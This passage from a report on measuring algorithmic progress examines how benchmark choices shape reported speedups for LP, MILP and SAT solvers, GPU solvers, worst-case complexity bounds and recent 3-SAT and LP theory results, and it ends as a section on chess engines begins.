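The measured speedup depends as much on the period studied as on the method of measurement. Bixby found that CPLEX's speed on LPs improved about 3,300-fold between 1988 and 2004, taking the best of three algorithms for each model. In 2012 he wrote that the standard LP algorithms had seen essentially no improvement since 2004. A study that starts in 2001 therefore misses most of the improvement.

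### How the test sets the number

Suppose a tester has three problems:

| Problem | Old solver | New solver | True speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 s | 10 s | 1 |
| B | 1,000 s | 10 s | 100 |
| C | 1,000,000 s (12 days) | 100 s | 10,000 |

With a time limit of 10,000 seconds, the old solver never finishes C. If the tester enters the limit as its running time, C counts as a speedup of 100. The geometric mean then depends on two choices that have nothing to do with the solvers:

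| Problems counted | Time limit | Average speedup |
|---|---|---|
| A and B, which both solvers finish | 10,000 s | 10 |
| A, B and C | 10,000 s | 22 |
| A, B and C | 100,000 s | 46 |
| A, B and C | None | 100 |
| B and C | 10,000 s | 100 |
| B and C | None | 1,000 |

Easy problems such as A lower the average, since neither program has much time to save. The time limit caps C's ratio, so a longer limit raises it. Adding more problems like C moves the average towards that ratio. This is why Koch and colleagues write that a tester can reach any speedup factor by including more problems that the old codes can't solve and allowing more time.

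They demonstrate it on their own MIPLIB 2017 results. Under PAR10, a common scoring rule, an unfinished problem counts as taking ten times the time limit, and under PAR100 it counts as taking a hundred times.

| Time limit | Limit entered as is | PAR10 | PAR100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 37 | 226 | 1,374 |
| 24 hours | 335 | 1,647 | 8,125 |

Speedup factors for the same solvers and problems range from 37 to 8,125. The factor of 335 is at least close to a true minimum, because the old programs needed more than 24 hours for each problem they left unfinished. The penalized scores depend on running times that nobody observed.

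Earlier studies of CPLEX, reviewed by Koch and colleagues, show how much easy problems lower the average speedup. Between version 5.0 (1997) and version 8.0 (2002), the mean speedup was about 12 on 758 MILPs, but 528 on the models that had taken the old version more than 27 hours. Between version 8.0 and version 12.5 (2012), the mean was 4.71 on 2,928 models, but 78.6 on those that were hard for the old version. The later comparison stopped each run after 10,000 seconds. Version 8.0 reached this limit on 732 models and version 12.5 on 87, so even 78.6 is too low.

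Vendors also choose how to score runs and which models to count. Gurobi's web page *Unmatched Performance* gives an 84-fold MILP speedup since version 1.1. It uses PAR10 with a limit of 10,000 seconds and counts only the 3,370 of 5,992 usable models in the bracket above 100 seconds. An earlier version of the page gave a 91-fold speedup, on a different machine and test set. FICO, which sells Xpress, reports a 14 per cent gain in MILP speed from version 9.5 to 9.8, or 24 per cent on models that take at least 100 seconds.

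The most public dispute over such choices came in 2018. Mittelmann (2019), who runs the field's best-known independent benchmarks, describes it in *Benchmarking Optimization Software*, a set of slides he updated in March 2026. At a conference that year, Gurobi presented results on 99 of the 240 MIPLIB 2017 problems and claimed to be 2.69 times faster than CPLEX and 5.51 times faster than Xpress. Only the full set of 240 is a benchmark set, and Gurobi apologized on the last day of the conference. The owners of CPLEX and Xpress then asked Mittelmann to remove their results, and he removed Gurobi's too. None of the three solvers appears in his latest MILP table, so outsiders can't repeat Koch and colleagues' comparison from public results alone.

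### Multiplying version by version

The largest speedups in the literature come from multiplying the speedups between successive versions of a solver. In 2007, Bixby ran 1,892 real-world MILPs on twelve versions of CPLEX, from 1.2 to 11, on identical machines with a time limit of 30,000 seconds. He compared each version with the next, using only the models that at least one of the two had solved, and took the geometric mean of the runtime ratios. The product of the eleven means was more than 29,000. Koch and colleagues also cite Lodi's direct comparison of versions 1.2 and 11.0 on 1,734 models, which found a mean speedup of 67.9.

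The two results differ by a factor of more than 400, and most of the difference must come from the way the chain changes its test set at every link. Take three versions of a solver, two models and a limit of 10,000 seconds:

| Model | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100 s | 10 s | 10 s |
| Q | Unfinished | Unfinished | 100 s |

From version 1 to version 2, only P counts, because neither version finishes Q, and the speedup is 10. From version 2 to version 3, the speedup is 1 on P and at least 100 on Q, for a geometric mean of 10. Multiplying the two steps gives a total speedup of $10 \times 10 = 100$. Comparing version 1 directly with version 3 gives 10 on P and 100 on Q, for a geometric mean of 32.

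The chained figure is correct if version 2 also made Q ten times faster to solve, a gain that went unseen because both runs hit the limit. If version 2 did not speed up Q and both runs stopped just short of finishing, the direct figure is correct. Multiplying the links therefore assumes that the models left out of each link's test gained as much as the models included in it.

This assumption could be wrong in either direction. Hard models usually gain more than easy ones, so the chain may be too low. But Koch and colleagues describe a typical history in which a new technique first makes a problem solvable, steady improvement follows, and later speedups come mostly from hardware. If each model improves for only a few years, the chain combines gains from different models into a total that few of them achieved. The direct comparison understates the speedup. CPLEX 1.2 solved only 15 per cent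 of Lodi's models within 30,000 seconds, against 67 per cent for version 11.0, so the time limit held down most of the ratios. The true average for a fixed set of models probably lies between 68 and 29,000, and the evidence doesn't narrow that range much further.

Later authors have extended this chain of speedups. Bixby judged the first Gurobi release roughly equal to CPLEX 11 and measured a further factor of 16.2 up to Gurobi 5.0, which brings the cumulative speedup to about 470,000 by 2012. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (Mazumder and Radchenko, 2016) quotes 780,000 for 1991 to 2015. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (Grötschel and Nešetřil, 2023) reproduces a chart by Bixby that reaches 3.5 million for 1990 to 2019. Taken literally, a factor of 3.5 million means that a model that the 2019 code solves in one second would take the 1990 code 40 days on the same computer.

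The largest single speedup, a factor of about ten, came with CPLEX 6.5 in 1998. Researchers had been publishing ideas for MILP, especially cutting planes, for about thirty years, but hardly any had reached commercial solvers. The CPLEX developers added as many of them as they could in that one release. Koch and colleagues' baseline of about 2001 comes after this jump, which is one reason their speedup factor of 50 is so much smaller.

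Later sources repeat such figures without their conditions. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) puts the MILP speedup since the early 2000s at three to six orders of magnitude. It cites, among others, Koch and colleagues, whose average of three orders of magnitude includes hardware improvements. Mittelmann's slides put the historic MILP speedup at a factor of one trillion, without separating hardware gains from software gains.

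### One problem from 2008 to 2024

A single LP called zib03 has a well-documented history. It has 29 million variables, 20 million constraints and 104 million non-zero entries.

| Year | Time | Method and machine |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Unsolved | Barrier codes needed about 256 GB of memory |
| 2009 | 139 days | CPLEX barrier, eight threads, data kept on disk |
| About 2020 | 16.5 hours | Modern CPU codes, 88 cores, 2 TB of memory |
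| 2024 | 916 seconds | First-order method on one graphics processor |

When researchers presented zib03 at a workshop in January 2008, simplex was unsuitable and few computers had enough memory for a barrier method. Christian Bliek solved it in April 2009 by letting CPLEX keep its data on disk. The run took about 60 steps of 56 hours each, and he left out the crossover. Because zib03 had not been solved before, there is no earlier run time from which to calculate a speedup.

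The next improvement was about 200-fold. The later machine held all the data in memory and had eleven times as many cores as the 2009 run had threads, and the programs were newer. Koch and colleagues don't separate the effects of these changes. The later run used only a tenth of the 2 TB of memory, so a computer with a few hundred gigabytes might have removed much of the delay in 2009.

The last improvement, from 16.5 hours to 916 seconds, is a factor of 65. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *cuPDLP-C*, obtained it with an Nvidia H100, a GPU (graphics processing unit) of the kind that AI companies use to train models. GPUs perform thousands of simple operations at once but handle factorizations badly, because much of a factorization has to happen in sequence. cuPDLP-C therefore uses a first-order method, which needs no factorization. For the problem of minimizing $c^{\top}x$ subject to $Ax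 \ge b$ and $x \ge 0$, it keeps a trial solution $x$ and a price $y$ for each constraint and repeats two updates:

$$x' = \max\bigl(0,\; x - \tau\,(c - A^{\top}y)\bigr),$$
$$y' = \max\bigl(0,\; y + \sigma\,(b - A(2x' - x))\bigr).$$

The constants $\tau$ and $\sigma$ are step sizes. The first line increases the variables that are worth more at current prices than they cost and reduces the others. The second line raises the price of any constraint that the solution violates. Each update consists mainly of multiplying the matrix $A$ by a list of numbers, which a GPU does quickly, but the method may need many thousands of updates and approaches the optimum only gradually.

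It therefore needs a stopping rule. cuPDLP-C stops when three relative errors fall below a tolerance $\varepsilon$: the violation of the constraints, the violation of the corresponding conditions on the prices, and the gap between the cost of the trial solution and the bound that the prices imply. If the cost and the bound are both about a million dollars, $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$ allows a gap of about 200 dollars, while $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$ allows about 2 cents. Lu and colleagues ran zib03 at $10^{-6}$, did not compute a basis, and excluded presolve and scaling from their timings. The method, the hardware, the accuracy and the timing rule all changed at once, so the factor of 65 is not a run-time speedup in the sense of reaching the same answer to the same problem on the same machine.

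Changing the tolerance can change a comparison between the same programs. On 49 public LPs that Mittelmann uses as a benchmark, cuPDLP-C, running on a GPU with its best presolve, averaged 25 seconds and solved 46 problems at $10^{-4}$, but averaged 110 seconds and solved 41 at $10^{-8}$. COPT, running on a CPU at $10^{-8}$, averaged 14 seconds and solved 48. cuPDLP-C therefore took 1.8 times as long as COPT when run at the looser tolerance and 8 times as long at the tighter one. On rail4284, the tighter tolerance raised cuPDLP-C's time from 6 seconds to 380.

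### GPU solvers in 2025 and 2026

Some very large LPs allow the separation that zib03 does not, because researchers have also published CPU times for PDLP, the Google program from which cuPDLP-C descends. *Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale* (2026) compares these with the times of a new GPU solver, SHARDLP, and of Gurobi on a CPU.

| Problem | Gurobi, CPU | PDLP, CPU | SHARDLP, GPU |
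|---|---|---|---|
| TSP-Gaia-10M | 28.1 h | 2.99 h | 335 s |
| Design Match | 32.4 h | 9.34 h | 373 s |
| Supply Chain | 2.5 h | 18.9 h | 224 s |

On TSP-Gaia-10M, the total speedup over Gurobi is about 300-fold. Switching to the first-order method gives a factor of 9.4, and moving to a GPU with newer code gives another 32. On Supply Chain, the total speedup is 40-fold. The first-order method alone is 7.6 times slower than Gurobi, but the GPU and newer code then speed it up by a factor of about 300. A researcher who tested the method only on CPUs might reasonably have rejected it for problems like this one. The algorithm's speedup depends on the hardware, so splitting the total into hardware and software factors gives different results depending on which changes first.

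On ordinary problems, the GPU's advantage is much smaller. Mittelmann's 2026 slides give average times on 65 LPs, the largest with around 30 million variables:

| Program | Processor | Average time | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPT | Intel CPU | 25.3 s | 65 |
| PDLP | Intel CPU | 421 s | 50 |
| cuPDLPx | H100 GPU | 41.1 s | 61 |
| cuOpt | H100 GPU | 22.4 s | 62 |
| COPT, GPU version | H100 GPU | 21.2 s | 64 |
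| COPT, GPU version | B200 GPU | 15.1 s | 64 |

The best GPU result is only 1.7 times faster than the best CPU result and leaves one problem unsolved. The time limits may also favour the GPU programs. Mittelmann's *Latest Progress in Optimization Software* lists limits of 15,000 seconds for CPU programs and 1,000 seconds for GPU programs in an edition of this benchmark run on the same kinds of processor. If the same limits apply here and each unsolved problem is counted as taking the full time limit, raising the GPU limit to 15,000 seconds could increase cuPDLPx's average from 41 seconds to about 50.

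Adding more GPUs doesn't help much at this size. According to *D-PDLP* (2026), four GPUs reduced the average time on Mittelmann's public problems by only about 13 per cent compared with cuPDLPx on one GPU, and COPT's CPU methods were the fastest and solved the most problems. Several GPUs are more useful when a problem is too big for one. SHARDLP solved a travelling-salesman relaxation with 1.2 billion variables in 933 seconds on eight GPUs, including set-up, while PDLP had taken 21 hours on a 32-core CPU.

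GPU programs are unreliable on huge LPs. Mittelmann ran four of them on twelve such problems, and the best, cuPDLPx, finished eight. Eleven of the LPs were finished by at least one program. A speedup measured on a huge problem that happens to suit one program is therefore weak evidence of the speedup on another huge problem.

The GPU methods themselves are improving quickly. Lu, Peng and Yang (2025) compared *cuPDLPx* with its predecessor on the same H100 and measured speedups of 2.5 to 5 times on 383 LPs derived from MIPLIB and 3 to 6.8 times on Mittelmann's set. They attribute only about 20 per cent extra speed to rewriting the program in a faster language. This is a run-time speedup in the strict sense. It took about two years, though a young method has more easy improvements left than simplex does.

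Developers' rankings of their own solvers need checking. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Relationships Among GPU-Accelerated First-Order Methods for Solving Linear Programming* that cuPDLPx's basic algorithm is a special case of the one in their own solver, HPR-LP, and report that HPR-LP performs best overall. But in Mittelmann's tests on the H100, HPR-LP averaged 64 seconds, compared with 41 for cuPDLPx.

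The newest solvers still take longer to reach higher accuracy. *H-PDLP* (October 2026) reports that its solver finished all 49 of Mittelmann's public problems at $10^{-4}$ accuracy, in 6.7 seconds on average with presolve. At $10^{-8}$ it finished 47, and the average rose to 22.3 seconds. This is around a threefold increase, a little less than cuPDLP-C's.

GPUs have changed MILP solving less than LP solving. In a March 2026 test of how quickly programs find good solutions to 233 MIPLIB problems, cuOpt on an H100 found a valid solution for 225 but proved optimality for 57. HiGHS, a free CPU solver, proved optimality for 97, and a composite representing an average commercial solver did so for 180. Branch and bound relies on restarting simplex from a basis, which first-order methods don't supply directly.

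### The four questions for solvers

MILP comparisons such as Koch and colleagues' require every solver to reach a proven optimum. LP comparisons now also have to specify the tolerance and whether the user needs a basis. Bixby notes that most LPs practitioners solve from scratch are the starting points of MILPs, where a basis is essential, so an approximate LP solution is often only part of what they need.

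Solver benchmarks measure elapsed time without accounting for how much hardware is used, so the speedup ratio counts a second on a CPU core the same as a second on a cluster. In the SHARDLP run, for example, eight GPUs worked for 593 seconds on the solution itself, or 79 GPU-minutes in total.

A solver has no training compute to spread over its uses, but an LP speedup can apply many times within a single use, because a branch-and-bound search may solve thousands of related LPs. Such a search benefits more from faster simplex restarts than from faster solution of a single LP from scratch, which is what LP benchmarks time.

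The MILP factor of 50 holds for problems that the old programs, from 2001, could finish in a day, and it can't serve as a measure of effective compute for harder ones. Koch and colleagues found that increasing the running time twelvefold, from 2 to 24 hours, let the old programs solve only 14 more problems, while the new programs solved 149 that the old ones could not finish at all. A computer 50 times faster would probably have let the old programs solve only some of those 149.

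## SAT solvers and the effect of problem size

In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) tested how much a faster computer would have helped old SAT solvers. They ran solvers from around 2000 on a computer from 2019 and recent solvers on a computer from 1999, and counted how many problems each combination solved.

### How clause learning works

SAT solvers usually take a formula as a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of several conditions to hold, such as "$a$ is false, or $b$ is false, or $c$ is true". The method that dominated until the late 1990s gives one variable a trial value, works out what follows, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. Clause-learning solvers also record the cause of each contradiction as a new clause. Suppose a formula contains the clause above and also "$a$ is false, or $b$ is false, or $c$ is false". The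 solver sets $a$ to true, guesses values for 20 unrelated variables, then sets $b$ to true. Now $c$ has to be both true and false. The solver adds the clause "$a$ is false, or $b$ is false", undoes the 20 unrelated guesses and sets $b$ to false. Without the new clause, it could reach the same contradiction once for every setting of those 20 variables, about a million times.

A learned clause takes time to derive and memory to store, so it helps only if it prevents enough work later in the same run. Solvers therefore delete many of their learned clauses, and Glucose, one of the recent solvers in the experiment, does so aggressively. Modern solvers also arrange their data so that they can ignore most clauses after each guess. How well these techniques work depends on the computer's memory and cache as well as its clock speed.

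### Six solvers on two computers

The old computer had a 467 MHz Pentium III processor and the new one a Xeon running at up to 3 GHz. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 MB of memory per problem on either machine. The test set was 200 problems, or instances, sampled from competitions held in 2009 and 2012.

| Solver | Year | Solved on 1999 computer | Solved on 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1996 | 73 | 76 |
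| zChaff | 2001 | 48 | 71 |
| siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 | 2019 | 77 | 195 |
| Virtual best of the old three | | 87 | 124 |
| Virtual best of the new three | | 124 | 198 |

Fichte and colleagues conclude that better algorithms mattered at least as much as better hardware. The best new solver on the old computer solved 106 instances, against 93 for the best old solver on the new computer. The virtual best solvers for these two combinations each solved 124.

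The software gain in this table depends heavily on the hardware. For the best single solvers, new software adds 33 solved instances on the old computer (from 73 to 106) and 102 on the new one (from 93 to 195). Changing both adds 122, so software accounts for 27 per cent of the total gain if it changes first and 84 per cent if the computer changes first. The gain on the new computer might have been larger on a harder test, because the new software solved 195 of the 200 instances.

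The choice of instances also favours the newer programs. The old solvers' developers finished their work before the competitions took place, while later developers have often tuned their programs on this collection. But Fichte and colleagues left out many recent competition problems because they were too large for the old computer, and new solvers might have had a bigger advantage on those.

On the new computer, most of the software gain came by 2008. MiniSat, from that year, solved 178 instances, 85 more than siege from 2003, while MapleSat19 solved only 17 more than MiniSat. Progress may have slowed after 2008, but so few instances were left unsolved that the test could not have shown much more progress anyway. Archivists have since packaged almost all released SAT solvers so that they run on current machines, which makes it easier to repeat the comparison on harder problems.

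Fichte and colleagues also ran a set of programs that the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote in a uniform style and without special tuning. These come closer to isolating the effect of the method:

| Knuth's program | 1999 computer | 2019 computer | 2019 computer, with preprocessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backtracking | 6 | 4 | 45 |
| Backtracking with look-ahead | 15 | 20 | 15 |
| Clause learning | 31 | 98 | 104 |

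Preprocessing, which simplifies the formula before the search, lets plain backtracking solve 41 more instances but clause learning only 6 more. The gains from preprocessing and clause learning overlap, as did those from several of the transformer components in Gundlach and colleagues' ablations.

### Why a count is not a speedup

An instance counts as solved whether the solver takes one second or just under the time limit, so a solver can become much faster without solving more instances. How many more it solves after a given speedup depends on how many instances previously needed slightly more time than the limit.

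Suppose that new software makes every run ten times faster, and so does a new computer. The old solver on the old computer would need the following times on 100 instances:

| Time needed | Instances |
|---|---|
| Under 900 seconds | 10 |
| 900 to 9,000 seconds | 10 |
| 9,000 to 90,000 seconds | 80 |

The old software on the old computer solves 10 instances within 900 seconds. Upgrading either one raises this to 20, and upgrading both raises it to 100. The new software therefore adds 10 instances on the old computer and 80 on the new one, although it is exactly ten times faster on both. The rise from 33 to 102 in the real experiment may have a similar cause, so it does not by itself show that the speedup depends on the hardware.

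The results for individual solvers are better evidence of such a dependence. MapleSat19 was the best of the new solvers on the new computer and the worst of them on the old one. On the new computer, siege solved 56 more instances than on the old one, but Grasp solved only three more. Fichte and colleagues suspect that MapleSat19 did poorly on the old computer because its data structures and tuning suit modern hardware, but they have no firm explanation.

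Converting the counts into a speedup requires running times. The simplest method, which Koch and colleagues used, is to average the speedups on the instances that both solvers finish. Others can calculate this from the raw data that Fichte and colleagues have published. On the new computer, however, siege solved 93 instances and MapleSat19 solved 195, so the average could cover at most 93 instances, and these would mostly be the easier ones. Another method is to raise the old solver's time limit until it solves as many instances as the new solver does in 900 seconds, then divide the raised limit by 900 seconds. This is similar to the compute-equivalent gain, since it holds the result fixed and compares budgets.

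The tie at 124 allows a rough estimate of that second ratio. Suppose the 2019 computer runs every program $h$ times faster than the 1999 one. To solve 124 instances on the 2019 computer, the new solvers would then need $900/h$ seconds per instance and the old solvers 900 seconds, so the software speedup at that level is also $h$. Koch and colleagues measured a hardware factor of about 20 between a Pentium III and a modern desktop computer. If a similar factor applies here, new software made SAT solving about 20 times faster for the easier three-fifths of the instances. This estimate is good only to an order of magnitude, because the hardware factor varies between solvers and the two groups may not have solved the same 124 instances. Calculating a doubling time for SAT, such as the two years that some tables give, requires better data.

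### Speedup as a function of problem size

For programs whose running time depends in a regular way on the problem size $n$, one can write the speedup as a function:

$$S(n) = \frac{t_{\text{old}}(n)}{t_{\text{new}}(n)}.$$

If a programmer rewrites a solver so that every step takes an eighth of the time, $S(n)$ is 8 at every size. A method that needs fewer steps usually gives a speedup that grows with $n$. Suppose an old SAT solver needs $2^{0.10n}$ steps for a formula with $n$ variables and a new one needs $2^{0.08n}$. Then $S(n) = 2^{0.02n}$:

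| Variables | Old solver's steps | New solver's steps | $S(n)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $2^{10}$ | $2^{8}$ | 4 |
| 200 | $2^{20}$ | $2^{16}$ | 16 |
| 400 | $2^{40}$ | $2^{32}$ | 256 |
| 500 | $2^{50}$ | $2^{40}$ | 1,024 |

At a billion steps a second, $2^{40}$ steps take about 18 minutes and $2^{50}$ take 13 days. In 18 minutes, the old solver can handle 400 variables and the new one 500. The old solver would need 13 days for 500 variables, so the new one is about 1,000 times faster on a formula of that size, while the largest formula solvable in 18 minutes grows by 25 per cent.

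The difference is so large because the running time is exponential. In sorting, by contrast, a large speedup does make much larger problems solvable. A simple method takes about $n^2$ steps and a good one about $n\log_2 n$, so the speedup $S(n)$ is about 50,000 for a million items. With a budget of $10^{12}$ steps, the simple method can sort a million items and the good one about 29 billion.

The average speedup over many runs depends on the mix of problem sizes. If both imaginary SAT solvers run on 1,000 formulas with 100 variables and one formula with 400, the geometric mean of the speedups is about 4, but total computing time falls by a factor of about 256 because the single large formula takes almost all of the time.

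### How far the parallel with training goes

$S(n)$ is closely related to the function $f(C)$ that Gundlach and colleagues use for training. To see this, express the speedup in terms of the old solver's budget. With $C$ steps, the old solver can handle $n = \log_2 C/0.10$ variables, and substituting this into $2^{0.02n}$ gives

$$S = C^{\,1-0.08/0.10} = C^{\,0.2}.$$

The gain from replacing an LSTM with a transformer was also a power of the budget, with an exponent of about 0.28. In both cases, the gain depends on which budget is held fixed. With $C = 2^{40}$, the solver gain is 256 if $C$ is the old solver's budget and 1,024 if it is the new one's.

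The formulas match because, under a scaling law, each reduction in loss requires a large increase in compute, much as each extra variable does in a hard problem. With the exponents from the published fits, halving the reducible loss takes about 31,000 times as much compute for an LSTM and about 1,700 times as much for a transformer. At $10^{22}$ operations, the fits give a reducible loss of 1.33 for the LSTM and 0.78 for the transformer, which is 42 per cent lower. An LSTM would need about 3,200 times as much compute to reach 0.78. As with the solvers, a very large ratio of compute corresponds to a moderate improvement at a fixed budget.

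The parallel is weaker in practice because developers choose their training budget, while solver users usually can't choose the size of their problem. A developer who spends more on training gets a better model and a larger advantage from the new method. Someone with a 100-variable formula gets a speedup of 4, however much computing time is available. The new solver's larger advantage at 500 variables helps only people who have problems of that size.

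The run time of real solvers also does not vary smoothly with problem size. Koch and colleagues cited larger speedups on larger models, but the number of variables is often a poor guide to difficulty. ojAlgo's *MIP Benchmark* (2026), a test by the makers of an open-source optimization library, started from 148 mixed-integer models with at most 1,000 variables and 1,000 constraints each. No solver could handle all of them, and each solved some that others could not. Measuring $S(n)$ on real problems would require instances that differ in size but are otherwise alike, or averages over many instances at each size.

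### A survey of 110 families of algorithms

In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) avoid having to choose instances by using mathematical bounds. They searched 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers for algorithms that guarantee an exact answer, and grouped them into 113 families by the problem they solve, such as sorting. An algorithm counts as an improvement if it lowers the family's worst-case bound, which is the number of steps the hardest input of size $n$ could require, ignoring constant factors. $S(n)$ is the bound of the first algorithm divided by that of the latest.

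For one family, nearest-neighbour search, the gain rises from 15 at $n = 100$ to about 4 million at $n = 10^8$. Sherry and Thompson convert such gains into yearly rates for 110 families at three sizes and compare them with the growth in processor performance from 1978 to 2017:

| Assumed $n$ | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
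| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

The rows of the table differ only in the assumed problem size $n$, since the inventions and their dates are the same throughout. The median algorithm family improves faster than hardware only when $n$ reaches about a trillion. An improvement rate of 15 per cent a year therefore means little unless the problem size is also given. Families also vary widely around the median. Just under half show little or no improvement even at large sizes, while 14 per cent improve by more than 1,000 per cent a year, mostly because somebody replaced an exponential method with a polynomial one.

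Progress within an algorithm family is also uneven over time. On average, a family has had only 1.44 improvements since its first algorithm, so a yearly rate averages one or two large steps over several decades. Hardware improved much more smoothly, so a doubling time summarizes its progress reasonably well, but it is little help in predicting progress in a family whose last improvement came in 1971.

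Ignoring constant factors is risky because an algorithm with a better bound may do far more work per step. The fastest known methods for multiplying matrices have such large constants that Sherry and Thompson know of no implementation. To check whether constants affected their results, they reconstructed full step counts for the first and last algorithms in 65 per cent of their families, and found almost the same gains as with the simplified bounds. This is reassuring for ordinary textbook algorithms, but they acknowledge that the most complicated algorithms are both the most likely to have large constants and the hardest to check.

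A worst-case bound can also miss practical progress. Clause learning raised the number of instances Knuth's program solved on the 2019 computer from 4 to 98, but this would not count as progress under Sherry and Thompson's criterion, because some formulas still take clause-learning solvers exponential time. Theoretical work on SAT has instead lowered the worst-case bound. Trying every assignment of $n$ variables takes $2^n$ steps. For 3-SAT, in which each clause has at most three variables, an algorithm from 1985 reduced this to about $1.618^n$ (Cook, 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*), a speedup of more than a billion at $n = 100$. By early 2026 the record was about $1.307^n$, and researchers were making only tiny improvements. The latest lowered the base from 1.307031594 to 1.307031578. Ignoring constants, its speedup reaches 2 at about 57 million variables, where neither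 algorithm would finish in any practical amount of time.

### The subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT

The theoretical record fell much further in October 2026, when OpenAI published a 3-SAT algorithm that disproves the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis, which dates from 1999, held that for some constant $c > 0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another algorithm, which an internal Claude model found on 16 October without human input. Both companies also published computer-checked proofs. The theorem has since become easier to follow, because Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass have posted a self-contained 18-page proof, according to Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

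Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, gives OpenAI's bound for a formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses as

$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\; 2^{\,O\left(n\,\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)},$$

where each $O$ stands for an unspecified constant factor. For large $n$ the exponent becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of $n$, so the speedup over any algorithm that takes $2^{cn}$ steps eventually grows without limit. By the standard of worst-case bounds, this is an enormous advance.

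The fraction shrinks extremely slowly, however. As an illustration, ignore the first factor, set the constant in the exponent to 1 and take logarithms to base 2:

| Variables | Exponent as a fraction of $n$ |
|---|---|
| $2^{16}$ | 1 |
| $2^{64}$ | 0.75 |
| $2^{256}$ | 0.5 |
| $2^{1024}$ | 0.31 |

A fraction of 1 means the bound is no better than trying every assignment. The earlier record of $1.307^n$ equals $2^{0.386n}$, so even with these generous assumptions the new bound beats it only above about $10^{168}$ variables, far more than the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the universe.

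The published algorithm needs even larger formulas before it can improve on exhaustive search. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider, one of the three researchers who ran the time-leap experiment, calculated this threshold from the parameters in the algorithm's paper. The version in the main text tries every assignment for any formula with fewer than $2^{10^{10}}$ variables. The version in an appendix, which achieves the stated bound, does so for any formula with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. No computer could store a formula that large, so the algorithm's speedup over exhaustive search is 1 or less on any formula a computer can store. Clause-learning solvers, by contrast, are far faster than exhaustive search on most practical problems.

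At $n = 1$ million, with the constant in the exponent again set to 1, Sherry and Thompson's method would estimate a gain of about $2^{33{,}000}$ for OpenAI's algorithm over exhaustive search. The true gain is zero, because the algorithm is exhaustive search at that size. Their check on constants can't rule out such cases, because a constant in an exponent has a far greater effect than one that multiplies the whole running time.

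Simpler versions of the algorithm may have lower thresholds, and researchers have discussed whether one could help in practice. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that none will ever beat clause learning. The published algorithm itself has not given practical solvers anything they can use.

The speedup also depends on what $n$ counts. A travelling-salesman problem can be translated into 3-SAT, but the translation adds so many variables that the new algorithm is no faster than the best existing method, which takes roughly $2^n$ steps for $n$ cities. If, for instance, 100 cities became 10,000 variables, an algorithm taking $2^{0.1n}$ steps for $n$ variables would need $2^{1000}$ steps, compared with about $2^{100}$ for the existing method.

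Recht (2026), in *Galactus the Devourer*, sees the episode as a sign that complexity theory has lost touch with practical efficiency. He traces the problem to 1965, when Jack Edmonds proposed judging an algorithm by how its running time grows over all problem sizes, however large. Edmonds warned against applying any such criterion too rigidly, and gave the simplex method as a case where it didn't settle how good the algorithm was. Recht is right that the bound is a poor guide to running times. But the theorem is about the limit as $n$ grows, and it removes the support for many hardness results that had assumed the hypothesis.

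### The strongly polynomial algorithm for LP

A month later, OpenAI settled a similar question about linear programming (LP). Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News on Linear Programming* that the company released a strongly polynomial algorithm on 24 November. Theorists had known since Leonid Khachiyan's 1979 work on the ellipsoid method that LP is solvable in polynomial time. But Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the older guarantee was only weakly polynomial, meaning that the number of arithmetic operations it allowed could grow with the number of digits in the problem's data as well as with the numbers of variables and constraints. A strongly polynomial algorithm removes the dependence on digits.

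The speedup here depends on more than one measure of problem size. Compared with a weakly polynomial method, the new algorithm's guarantee is most valuable for an LP whose coefficients have thousands of digits. Practical solvers mostly store each coefficient in 64 bits, so coefficient length hardly varies between industrial models. Removing the dependence on that length, as the theorem does, therefore makes little difference to most users.

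The algorithm was less than two weeks old at the start of December 2026, so it is too early to say whether any of its ideas will speed up a solver. The ellipsoid method is a discouraging precedent. It had a polynomial guarantee, which the usual forms of the simplex method lacked, but it was much slower in practice and never replaced simplex.

OpenAI's disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, released on the same day, has the opposite implication for theory and equally little effect on running times. It shows that on some problems, even the shortest route along the edges from one corner to another has more steps than any polynomial allows. A simplex method that only moves from corner to corner therefore can't have a polynomial guarantee. Huiberts reports an AI model's estimate that the smallest example the proof constructs has $10^{10^{19}}$ dimensions. Real simplex codes also slightly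 change the constraints or costs as they run. She and her colleagues had already proved that simplex methods that slightly change the constraints' bounds run in polynomial time.

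## Chess engines: turning Elo into multiples of computing time

The user of a chess engine chooses how much compute to use on each move, much as a developer chooses how much to use in training, and more compute usually produces stronger play. Chess is therefore the closest run-time counterpart to the scaling laws for language models. But chess programmers record progress in Elo points, and converting points into a multiple of computing time requires knowing how many points a given increase in computing time adds.

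### Why more time gives stronger play

The tree of possible moves grows exponentially with its depth. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, give the example of a game with 10 possible moves at every turn. Looking four plies ahead (a ply is one move by one side) means evaluating 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means evaluating a million. A deeper search finds threats that a shallower one misses, and it relies less on the scoring function's estimates.

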